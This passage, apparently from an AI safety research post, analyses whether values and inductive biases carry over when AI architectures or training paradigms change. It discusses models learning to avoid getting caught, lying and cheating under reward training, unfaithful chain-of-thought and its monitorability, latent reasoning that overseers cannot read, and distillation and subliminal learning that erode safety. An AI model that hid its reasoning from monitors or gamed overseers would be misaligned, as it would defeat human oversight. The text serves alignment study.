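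Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for lessons about AI safety, thinks a new paradigm would remove this connection. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts a shift to "brain-like AGI", which would use learning methods like those of the human brain. He takes the brain as proof that far more powerful methods exist, since people invented farming, science and computers with the same brain design. He answers the objection that this would only be another kind of machine learning by arguing that kinds of machine learning differ enormously. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he gives the example of MuZero, a program that learned games by planning and collecting rewards. He expects brain-like AGI to be more like MuZero than like a language model in matters of safety.

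His argument runs as follows:

1. Skilled behaviour needs an explanation, because random outputs almost never achieve anything difficult.
2. For today's language models, the explanation is mostly that a person would write the same thing in similar circumstances.
3. Pretraining produces this imitation directly. When the next letter in the text is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context.
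4. A brain-like system has no such mechanism. It acts on plans, and past and present rewards determine what it wants.
5. Watching people teaches it facts about them without making it share their aims.
6. So unless its reward function makes kindness rewarding in itself, it will treat people as things to use.

Human learning differs at the third step. For a person, hearing a sentence and speaking one are different activities, and the first doesn't automatically turn into the second. People do imitate each other, but Byrnes argues that they do it because they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding because a friend they admire does it, but avoid it if someone they despise does it.

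For the fifth step, Byrnes imagines seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that queuing leads to ice cream and that nobody minds. This is useful if the observer wants ice cream, but it creates no wish to fit in or to be fair to Ahmed. Most people do feel such wishes, which Byrnes attributes to social drives in the brain's reward function. He guesses that these drives could be written in only dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and he is trying to work out what those lines are. On his account, a learner could closely resemble the human brain and still lack human values, so the anchor would have to be in the reward function.

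To support the second step, Byrnes invents some numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. A model with random weights might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing it. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, training on feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Pretraining then doubles the model's chance about 156 times and everything after it about 8 times, so pretraining accounts for roughly 95% of the doublings. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* similarly compares the later stages to a market in which earlier training has already ruined most of the traders and post-training only moves money between the remaining rich ones.

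This measure works better for abilities than for values. If a pretrained model is equally likely to tell the truth or to say what the reviewer approves of, doubling the probability of either rule makes it certain. Eight doublings would be more than enough to choose between them. Pretraining can therefore supply nearly all of a model's skill while a brief later stage determines which of two human-like rules it follows.

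Byrnes also argues that when rewards depend on what an overseer can see, a powerful learner will end up with the rule "don't get caught". In a system that keeps learning, each action brings a new reward, which corrects mistaken generalizations as they appear, so he thinks generalization often matters less than language-model researchers assume. He thinks it does matter when the system deliberately avoids an experience or when an action can't be undone, and one of his examples of the latter is creating a new AGI.

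### What Byrnes concedes, and his 2026 update

Byrnes agrees that current models generally seem nice, that this is some evidence in their favour, and that it is implausible that they are only pretending in order to scheme. Nice behaviour in human text mostly stays nice when circumstances change, and models learn that pattern by imitating the text. Training on human feedback then removes much of the incoherent and bad-tempered behaviour that they also learn in pretraining.

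He is less comfortable with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, because it rewards success however the model achieves it. He cites users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. Some of this came from faulty training tasks, which developers can fix, but he doesn't know whether they could remove the whole effect. So his concern about language models grows with the share of their behaviour that comes from rewards, even if the architecture stays the same.

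Byrnes discusses artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He claims that only imitation of people or consequentialism can explain impressive feats in practice. Consequentialism here means wanting some future outcome and searching for actions that bring it about. If language models go on relying on imitation, he expects them never to get far beyond human data, and another paradigm to overtake them. If someone modifies them to go further, he expects the modification to rely on consequentialism. On this argument, imitation, the source of the models' niceness, would play a smaller role in either case.

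In the comments, Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks whether they could build new sciences, as people did. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, or errors would pile up. Byrnes argues that only a process that checks ideas against their consequences could do this for so long, and that over the centuries this process would dilute what the models had learned from human text. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he also argues that if a language model did learn continually through repeated updates to its weights, the learning would come from the program running those updates, not from imitation.

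The claim that there are only two explanations is the weakest part of the argument. People update on surprising observations, which is neither imitation nor an obviously dangerous pursuit of goals. The two can also combine. One commenter on the 2026 essay asks why a model that starts from imitation and then learns from rewards could not become a consequentialist with human-like goals. Human inventors check their ideas against consequences and most of them are not ruthless, so a model that imitates how they work well enough might also acquire their restraint. Byrnes replies that models are good at imitating what a person knows today and what the same person would know after a month of study, but not at imitating the learning itself when the subject is absent from the training data.

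No experiment has settled this question. The work on emergent misalignment supports Byrnes's view that a model's character comes largely from human text. It also shows that fairly little further training can change that character, but gives no reason to think the change must always be towards ruthlessness.

### Two replies

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that a new paradigm would abandon imitation. He argues that nearly every approach lets developers mix human data with rewards, and that they would do so because this produces useful results sooner. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, he suggests that if something like MuZero returned, it would probably contain a language model. He also expects training on human feedback, interpretability (studying a network's internal workings) and methods of controlling untrusted AI systems to carry over.

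Byrnes answers that if Alice hears Bob say something in a certain situation, a module that made her repeat his words whenever the situation recurred would hinder her thinking. Being able to predict Bob is useful, but it doesn't by itself give her a reason to behave like him. Greenblatt replies that this example poorly describes what language models gain from imitation, since training on miscellaneous computer code improves them in many other settings.

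Go programs give some support to each side. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against itself, much as Greenblatt expects. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became stronger than AlphaGo. So developers may need imitation to get a new paradigm working and then drop it once rewards alone do better. Human data could stay valuable for longer in general-purpose systems because they have no scoring rule as clear as Go's.

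Greenblatt's other reply is that people might hand over all technical and strategic work to AI systems before anyone needs a new paradigm. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs* (2026), an essay on Redwood Research's blog, describes this as letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt would hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires. The systems would have to not be scheming against people, and be aligned and effective enough to align the next generation. The essay also considers partial deference, in which people trust AI systems with some tasks that are hard to check and keep others for themselves.

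If this worked, today's methods would only need to make the first of these systems trustworthy, and that system would deal with later paradigms. Greenblatt has guessed that careful use of current methods could reduce the risk of a handover to superintelligence to perhaps 25%, and says he could be persuaded of a considerably lower figure. One critic answered that a safe handover already requires solving the hardest parts of the problem, because people would have to recognize research that looks good but is wrong and ensure that the systems' more powerful successors stay aligned.

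Even if language models did reach AGI safely, Byrnes expects them to invent the more dangerous paradigm anyway, unless they turn out to be wiser and better at cooperating than people. Greenblatt's plan depends on the models being wise enough to hold off on that paradigm until they know how to develop it safely. Someone more capable might then be in charge when the change came, but that gives no reason to think the old biases would survive it.

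### Why models reason in text that people can read

Today's architecture also makes models write down much of their harder reasoning, and a new design could remove this effect. A transformer with 80 layers can do at most about 80 steps of computation in a row before it outputs a token. It can do a great deal in parallel within each layer, but information from the top layer can return to the bottom one only through the token the model has just written. In a single pass, the model therefore can't solve a problem that needs 1,000 dependent steps. By writing intermediate results and reading them again, it gets another 80 layers with every token.

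Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) formalize this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Standard complexity theory implies limits on what a transformer can compute if it must answer immediately. If it can first generate a number of intermediate tokens that grows polynomially with the length of the input, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

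The limit on serial steps explains why models reason through tokens, and pretraining on human text explains why those tokens form sentences that people can follow. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a new but fragile opportunity for safety, since people or other AI systems can read the reasoning and look for signs of bad intentions. But models need to write out their reasoning only when a task is hard enough. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) gave models hints to the answers of test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only 25% of the time on average. Using a hint takes few serial steps, so a model doesn't need to write that part down.

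Latent recurrence, in which a model passes internal numbers back through its layers without first turning them into words, would relieve the pressure to fit reasoning into text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. A list of 4,096 internal numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can carry up to 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much, but people can't read it. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model trained to feed its last layer's output back in as the next input, without choosing a word. The method beat written reasoning on a logic task that required planning (97% against 77.5%), but did worse on school mathematics (34% against 43%). The model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) instead runs the same block of layers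 repeatedly before each word.

An automated search might adopt such a design for a small gain in accuracy, since none of the published scores measures readability. We don't know whether that would change the model's values. Written reasoning has to use words that people made for their own purposes, which may keep a model's intermediate steps closer to human ones, but I know of no test of this. We would more certainly lose the readable text. Recurrent networks can still be studied, and at least one interpretability researcher finds them easier to study than language models, but studying them takes far more work than reading a transcript.

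A new paradigm could remove both causes at once. A brain-like system that learned only from rewards would have internal recurrence, and nothing in its training would lead it to think in English.

### Which biases each change would keep

The table lists the changes roughly in order of size. Only the row on emergent misalignment is based on behavioral tests, and those tests changed the training data, not the learner. The other rows' entries about values are inferences.

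| Change | Likely to keep | Likely to alter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data only (emergent misalignment) | All biases of architecture and optimizer | Conduct far outside the subject of the new data | Domingues and colleagues, on eight models |
| A small component, such as normalization or the activation function | A broad preference for simple functions, in most cases | How soon a model finds a rule, and which subjects it learns easily | Singh and colleagues; Teney and colleagues; small models |
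| Recurrence or a state-space layer in place of attention | Coarse simplicity bias, and broad concepts if the data stays the same | The lean towards low sensitivity, and the ease of copying and matching | Bhattamishra and colleagues; Gonon and colleagues; Conwell and colleagues, for vision |
| Latent recurrence | Most of what the model learns from text | The pressure to reason in readable words | Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs; small experiments by Hao and colleagues |
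| Optimizer | Average accuracy, and often the concepts a network represents | Which cue decides an answer, and whether separate cases share one rule | Dragutinović and colleagues; Cortesi and colleagues; no tests on values |
| Training objective | Concepts that are prominent in the data | Grammatical rules, and recall of facts in reverse | Ahuja and colleagues; Nie and colleagues, with other differences uncontrolled |
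| Learning paradigm: rewards without imitation | Coarse simplicity bias, and concepts that help prediction | The direct route from human conduct to the system's own | Byrnes's argument; no experiment on a comparable system |

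## How values pass down a chain of successors when the learner changes

A new learner may draw a different rule from the same lessons. If it then produces the lessons for its own successor, the differences can build up over generations. Language evolution researchers studied such chains long before AI systems trained one another, because people learn language from others who learned it the same way.

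Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up. In their model of iterated learning, each learner does four things:

1. It receives data d from its predecessor, and nothing else.
2. It works out the posterior probability of each hypothesis h by Bayes' rule, P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) · P(h).
3. It samples one hypothesis, so it adopts a hypothesis with posterior probability 0.7 seven times in ten.
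4. It uses that hypothesis to produce new data for the next learner.

All the learners have the same prior, P(h). Far enough down the chain, the probability that a learner holds h is simply P(h), whatever the first learner believed. To see why, suppose that one generation already holds its hypotheses in the proportions of the prior. Each possible set of data then turns up exactly as often as a learner with that prior expects, P(d), and averaging the posterior over all the data gives back the prior:

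Σ P(h | d) · P(d) = P(h)

The next generation therefore has the same proportions. Other proportions move towards these, as long as learners sometimes adopt a hypothesis that differs from their teacher's. Griffiths and Kalish explain that the first learner's data is only one piece of evidence, while the prior affects learning in every generation.

If the prior favours human-like rules, this result supports the anchor argument, since a chain could recover even from a generation that learned badly. But the result requires every learner to have the same prior, which is roughly true of human parents and children but may not be true of AI systems that redesign their successors.

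### Switching to a learner with a different prior

Suppose rule A is human-like and rule B is not. The two rules disagree about every example, and a teacher's example matches the teacher's rule 90% of the time. If many chains run in parallel and the learners' prior for A is 0.8, the share of current systems that hold A settles at 0.8.

Now the designers switch to a learner whose prior for A is 0.3. If it sees one example, its posterior for A is

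after an example that fits A: 0.9 · 0.3 / (0.9 · 0.3 + 0.1 · 0.7) = 0.794

after an example that fits B: 0.1 · 0.3 / (0.1 · 0.3 + 0.9 · 0.7) = 0.045

A teacher with rule A gives an example that fits A nine times in ten, so its pupil learns A with probability 0.9 · 0.794 + 0.1 · 0.045 = 0.719. For a teacher with rule B, the probability is 0.1 · 0.794 + 0.9 · 0.045 = 0.120. The share in the next generation is therefore

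next x = 0.719 · x + 0.120 · (1 − x)

Starting from 0.80, this gives 0.60, then 0.48, then 0.41. The distance to 0.30 shrinks to about 60% of its previous size with each generation, because 0.719 − 0.120 = 0.599.

With five examples, anywhere from none to five can fit A, so the calculation has six cases. For instance, a teacher with rule A gives four that fit A with probability 5 · 0.9⁴ · 0.1 = 0.328, and the pupil's posterior for A is then 0.997. Adding up the six cases gives a pupil a 0.976 probability of learning A from a teacher with A and 0.010 from a teacher with B. Each generation now leaves 96.5% of the distance.

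| Generation after the switch | Share of A, one example | Share of A, five examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Both columns tend to 0.30, but with five examples the chain takes about 20 generations to close half the gap, and with ten it would take about 320. Teaching with more examples doesn't change where the chain ends, but it can slow the chain so much that the endpoint doesn't matter in practice.

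This reassuring result depends on every example separating the two rules. Most ordinary lessons fit both the truth rule and the approval rule, so they leave the learner with its prior. If only one example in ten separates A from B, and the learner sees a single example, the share falls from 0.80 to 0.33 in one generation. Only lessons that would have come out differently under the rival rule protect a value, and a huge training set may contain few of them.

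### Learners that pick the most probable rule

Griffiths and Kalish also studied learners that always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. In the one-example case, such a learner adopts whichever rule the example fits if its prior for A is between 0.1 and 0.9. One example in ten misleads the pupil, whichever rule the teacher holds, so A's long-run share is 0.5. The switch from a prior of 0.8 to 0.3 doesn't change this share. But if the prior for A falls below 0.1, the learner picks B whatever example it sees.

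The result is very different when some examples fit both rules, because the learner then always chooses the rule its prior favours. If half the examples fit both, the paper's formula gives the favoured rule a long-run share of 0.92, so A's share would be 0.92 under the prior of 0.8 and 0.08 under the prior of 0.3. The strength of the preference hardly matters, since priors of 0.51 and 0.49 would give the same two shares. A slight change to an optimizer could therefore, in principle, reverse which rule prevails in a long chain.

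It isn't clear whether a neural network is more like a learner that samples hypotheses from a Bayesian posterior or one that picks the most probable hypothesis. The million training runs by Mingard and colleagues suggest sampling, since SGD found functions about as often as sampling from the posterior would. But Griffiths and Kalish note that one can interpret gradient descent in neural networks as a search for the most probable hypothesis. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines the same distinction in the estimates that trained language models give.

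Experiments on people agree with the theory in simple cases. Kalish and colleagues (2007) had people learn how one quantity depends on another, using each person's answers to teach the next. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), the chains converged on a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever relationship the first person had seen. But the basic theory leaves out the need to communicate. In chains of people learning an artificial language, the language develops a systematic structure if they must also use it to make themselves understood, and degenerates if they don't.

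### Fresh lessons and selection

The chain reaches the prior only if each learner hears from nobody but its predecessor. Suppose that a person who holds rule A teaches one learner in five, and predecessors teach the rest. With p and q for the two probabilities of learning A (0.719 and 0.120 with one example), the share settles where

x = 0.2 · p + 0.8 · [p · x + q · (1 − x)]

This gives 0.46 with one example and 0.89 with five, although the prior is still 0.3. Good teaching and fresh human lessons reinforce each other, because each correction then lasts for many generations. A developer could use the original human text and human feedback at every generation instead of letting each system rewrite them. But the lessons would still have to distinguish between the rules, and the people giving them would have to hold A.

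The result also fails when developers select which systems teach. If developers can identify half of the systems that hold B and discard them before they can teach, the share of A among the remaining teachers settles at 0.70 with one example per generation. The test has to come from outside the chain, because a predecessor that has learned the approval rule may fail to flag a successor that has learned it too.

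A third way is to change the teaching over time. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) cites a model of language evolution with n possible languages, in which chains with fixed-length lessons stop learning anything new after roughly log n · log log n rounds. The paper proves that a modified training schedule can stop the prior from pulling the chain away from its first hypothesis.

Guo and colleagues tried selection with real language models, running chains of ten generations with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original base model on them, so only text passed from one generation to the next. They measured how systematically sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical forms. When the chain began with ordinary text, this measure rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell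 to 0.31 by the tenth. When it began with artificially regular text, the measure rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33.

Two different starting texts thus produced nearly the same result, as the theory predicts for learners with a shared prior. The structure lasted only when the researchers kept the 70% of passages that a larger model scored highest for coherence and for how well a reader could summarize them or answer questions about them. Keeping a random 70% did not preserve it.

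Part of the decline may come from the text-generation settings, which excluded the least likely words at every step. That would wear away rare forms even if the learner had no bias. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) similarly warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, so a chain of them can lose information as well as settle on a prior. Guo and colleagues measured grammar rather than values, and they never changed the learner. A closer test of succession would teach a value to the first model and switch to another base model halfway down the chain.

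### Copying the weights

Developers often copy a model's weights and train the copy further, so a successor doesn't have to learn everything from its predecessor's output. It starts with weights that already fit many of the old training examples. In the two-weight model of truth and approval, gradient descent did not change such weights.

Language models keep much of what they have learned when they are trained further. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Factual knowledge and an internal direction that separates true statements from false ones had mostly formed in pretraining and changed little afterwards. But models often become less safe when developers train them further for reasoning or a specialist subject. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) traces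 this to the new abilities masking the old safety mechanisms without removing them. Training a small set of added weights restored the safe behaviour. So a successor can inherit a value that has no effect on its behaviour until someone notices the problem and repairs it.

### Distilling a transformer into another architecture

Even when the architecture changes, a new model can copy the many transformer weights that lie outside the attention layers. Engineers do this because state-space and recurrent models run faster on long texts but are expensive to train from scratch. *RADLADS* (2025) describes the usual method. The new layers first learn to reproduce the outputs of the attention layers they replace, and then the whole model learns to match the original's predictions.

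In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) converted Pythia-1B, a transformer with a billion weights, into a state-space model with no attention. They copied the embeddings and the parts that process each position separately, and used a billion tokens to train the new layers to imitate attention. They then trained everything except the embeddings on another nine billion tokens of ordinary text. The total of ten billion tokens was about 3% of the number used to train the original model. The first line of the table gives perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better), and the other scores are percentages.

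| Test | Transformer | Converted model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 13.86 | 14.01 |
| Social IQA (common sense) | 39.87 | 40.23 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 47.16 | 42.38 |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 42.07 | 32.74 |

When Moudgil and colleagues distilled the transformer directly into a standard state-space model, without the careful starting point, the new model's perplexity stayed above 100. So most of what the successor inherited depended on copied weights and on a close match between old and new layers.

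The largest loss, on LAMBADA, fits the transformer's advantage at matching and copying, since the missing word appears earlier in the text in about 80% of the passages. The new architecture's bias affected the successor even though the successor had inherited most of its weights and nearly matched the average prediction.

Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* that earlier conversions often matched the original model on tests of knowledge but fell short when the model had to write out mathematics or code. Their student models, which combine a recurrent memory with attention to the most recent text, recovered most of the original's performance in many settings and sometimes exceeded it. The team converted finished assistants as well as base models, so any trained habits of refusal or honesty went through the conversion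 too.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a transformer's safety behaviour before and after it was converted into a different kind of network. Encouragingly, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found that a detector of harmful requests trained on a transformer also worked on a state-space model once they rotated the transformer's internal space to line up with the state-space model's. A successor may therefore have a similar concept of harm but still not refuse the same requests.

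Distillation can weaken safety even when the teacher and student are both transformers. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that simple distillation to improve reasoning systematically weakened the students' safety. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on the refusals that OpenAI's o1-mini gave to about 28,000 multilingual jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), and this training also compromised the students' safety. Examples of the right conduct were not enough to give the students the disposition behind it. The pipeline in *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024), an earlier conversion project, included supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences after distillation. A developer who does this is teaching the assistant's conduct again, and the new architecture's inductive bias affects what the new model learns.

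### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also transfer traits that no reader would find in the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026, calling it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a teacher model that is given a prompt about loving cats and continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained only on those numbers sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

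The effect does not depend on language. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a version in which a network learns to recognize handwritten digits but also has extra outputs that play no part in the task. A student with the same starting weights learns to copy only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student gets better at recognizing digits even though its training includes no images of them.

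A short calculation shows why the shared start matters. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let the matrix J describe how small changes in the weights alter the outputs on the student's training data. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J·Δ. A gradient step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights in proportion to Jᵀ·J·Δ. The overlap of this step with the teacher's own change is

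Δ · (Jᵀ·J·Δ) = |J·Δ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction whatever the data is about, unless the change doesn't show up in the data at all. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem covers only the first step near the shared starting point, and that later steps can move in other directions. With different starting weights, the student's J differs from the teacher's, and the overlap could be positive or negative.

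Cloud and colleagues found that a model could pass on traits through number sequences largely only when teacher and student shared a base model. Later results are mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals would transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction, and found no transfer. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. A Qwen student then named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student named it in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

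In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated the ways two models can differ. They ran thousands of number experiments and counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
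| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Matched starting weights are not strictly necessary, but the effect is far weaker without them. Pythia and OLMo are both transformers, so the last row is weak evidence about a successor that isn't one. Tang and colleagues also found the effect with plain SGD and when they trained all the weights. The 
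second result is evidence against the claim that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. Abilities can pass from teacher to student in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student became better at counting letters after training on unrelated answers from a teacher that was good at it. A Nemotron student gained almost nothing from a Qwen teacher's answers (9.5%, against 9.3% for its control), although it reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

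Changing the base model would therefore block most of this transfer when the successor learns from numbers, but it may not when the successor learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text and learn from the teacher's probabilities at every position. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students with the teacher's own base model had no consistent advantage. When the researchers kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and left animal names out of the loss, transfer dropped sharply, and between two sizes of Pythia it almost vanished in one direction. Across different models, then, much of the signal may be fairly explicit but absent from the text that a person would check.

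Hauzenberger and colleagues' conversions use the same kind of signal, since their students learn from the teacher's 256 most likely tokens at each position. A preference for flattering or honest words could pass to a new architecture this way. The experiments so far cover preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in small models. If values behave similarly, a developer who changes the base model to remove a hidden flaw could also lose good habits that nobody knew were passing through the data.

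## Ways to build in or test a bias before a new design is adopted

A developer who changes the base model could try to build in the bias the new network should have, or test for it before adopting the design. Pascanu and colleagues propose putting biases into the optimizer. Other researchers work on the starting weights, the first training data or the network's internal representations.

### Starting weights from a chosen prior

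McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, wrote down a prior and then looked for starting weights that would make a network learn as if it had that prior. The prior covers formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. One such language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. A program builds the rules at random from a short list of operations, such as "repeat one or more times". Simpler rules, meaning those with fewer operations, are more probable.

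The starting weights come from meta-learning, in which a network practises learning. Each round has four steps:

1. The program draws a language from the prior and produces training strings and test strings.
2. A copy of the network learns from the training strings in the ordinary way.
3. The copy predicts the test strings.
4. The copy's errors determine a small change to the original starting weights, so that the next copy would learn this language better.

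After 25,000 rounds, an LSTM with these starting weights learned 56 test languages from about as few examples as a Bayesian program built for such problems. An LSTM with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. (The researchers call the method inductive bias distillation, although no model learns from another's outputs.)

In English the benefit was much smaller. After training on 8.6 million words of parents' speech to children, the network with the chosen prior reached a perplexity of 19.66, against 19.75 for a standard one. The prior helped more when there was less text. A small network trained on one thirty-second of the words reached 51.2 with the prior, against 57.4 for a standard one (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023, preprint).

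McCoy and Griffiths also tested the effect of removing operations from the prior. As expected, without "repeat" the network needed more examples to learn formal languages with repetition. The results in English were less clear. The chosen prior made networks assign a higher probability to a sentence they had just processed, but this effect remained when the researchers removed the operation they had thought responsible. The researchers conclude that the bias is less predictable on tasks unlike those used to instil it. A prior about honesty would probably have the same problem, since a network would practise on invented moral rules and then have to learn from real conduct. The method also worked less well with transformers than with LSTMs.

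In their *Comment* on the paper, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) deny that the network has acquired a prior. A prior in their sense is part of what the learner optimizes, so it influences learning throughout training, whereas good starting weights affect only where training begins. With 10 or 100 training strings, the original experiments stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network overfitted on all 56 languages, though much more on some than on others.

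They also tested a language in which some number of As must be followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, the network put the end of the string in the right place only up to 38 As. The Bayesian program learned the exact rule. The network had still received a perfect original score, because that score was based on only the 25 most frequent strings, which are short.

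Goodale et al. (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, offer another explanation of the gains. They find that meta-training gives the network useful mechanisms, such as counters, and that training on a single well-chosen language can help as much as training on 5,000. If so, the network learned faster because it had acquired these mechanisms, and its preferences between rules may have changed much less than the designers intended.

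### How a built-in preference can fade

Whether starting weights still matter at the end of training depends on the training recipe, as the image classifiers of Das and colleagues showed. One of the causes they identify is weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If nothing in the data restores a weight, the share of its starting value that remains is about

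e^(−λ·H)

where λ is the strength of the decay and H is the sum of all the step sizes. With λ = 0.1 and 100,000 steps of average size 0.0002, λ·H is 2 and about 14% remains.

Slight weight decay could weaken a value, as the two-weight model of truth and approval shows. A model that starts at a = 0 and t = 1 already follows the truth rule, and plain gradient descent leaves it there. With slight weight decay, it drifts towards the smallest weights that still fit the data, a = 0.4 and t = 0.2. Its score for a falsehood that the reviewer approves is then 0.8·(1 − e^(−λ·H)), which rises from 0 towards 0.8 as λ·H grows.

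| λ·H | Share of the built-in preference left | Score for an approved falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1% | 0.79 |

The training loss stays close to zero throughout, so the developer would see nothing wrong. A few training cases in which truth and approval differ would stop the drift, because the loss would rise as soon as the model moved towards approval. A built-in bias should therefore last if it keeps lowering the loss, but it is more likely to fade where the data fits either rule, which is where the developer needed it.

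### Formal languages before English

A simpler way to influence the starting weights is to train a network briefly on a formal language and then on ordinary text. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) call this pre-pretraining in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*. Their best language consists of many types of brackets. Every bracket that opens must close, but the pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. They chose it because it has long-distance dependencies like those in grammar and because theory suggests that transformers can learn it in a way that extends to longer strings.

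Hu and colleagues first trained a transformer with a billion weights on about 30 million tokens of brackets. It then needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that a standard model reached after 1.63 billion, or 33% fewer. Training on random strings instead made the model worse, and so did training too long on brackets. They also found that the network kept using what it had learned from the brackets. They identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets, trained the network on English, and then switched off the other half. The network did better with the bracket heads than with a random half.

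*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports continued gains from abstract data in models with up to 1.3 billion weights and on up to 10 billion tokens. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 7 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens. In one comparison of 3-billion-weight models, the one trained first on brackets scored 62.3 on general tests after 63 billion tokens of text, while the standard model scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The bracket training took about 1% of the computation. At 7 billion weights the average gain was 0.6 points, about half the gain at 3 billion.

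The benefit survives long training, but it doesn't seem to come from a preference for grammatical structure, as Hu and colleagues had thought. Across 12 combinations of model size and training text, Yamaguchi and colleagues found only one stable improvement in grammar, compared with ten in general performance. The models also got better at finding and repeating something from much earlier in a text. A warm-up task with no nested structure, in which cells in a grid change according to fixed rules, worked about as well as the brackets. Like the brackets, it requires the model to look up a particular earlier position. Looking things up helps predict almost any text, so further training would tend to preserve that ability. A developer who used stories to build in a preference for honesty could similarly see better scores and credit them to a preference that the model never acquired.

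### Borrowing a bias from another network or from people

A developer could also use the old architecture to train the new one. MIT EECS's *Guided learning lets "untrainable" neural networks realize their potential* describes a method in which a target network learns to match a guide network's internal representations layer by layer, not just its outputs. Even an untrained guide can help, because its architecture already organizes information in a particular way. In principle, an untrained transformer could guide a successor with a different architecture through early training and pass on some of the old bias. Nobody seems to have tested whether this affects how the successor generalizes a value, and the bias might fade once guidance stops.

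Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, trained a teacher model to imitate the choices in THINGS, a collection of millions of human judgements about which of three pictured objects is the odd one out. They then used the teacher to estimate similarities in a much larger set of images, and fine-tuned existing vision models to reproduce those similarities. The fine-tuned models matched human judgements better on both fine distinctions and broad categories, and they generalized better, including to out-of-distribution images.

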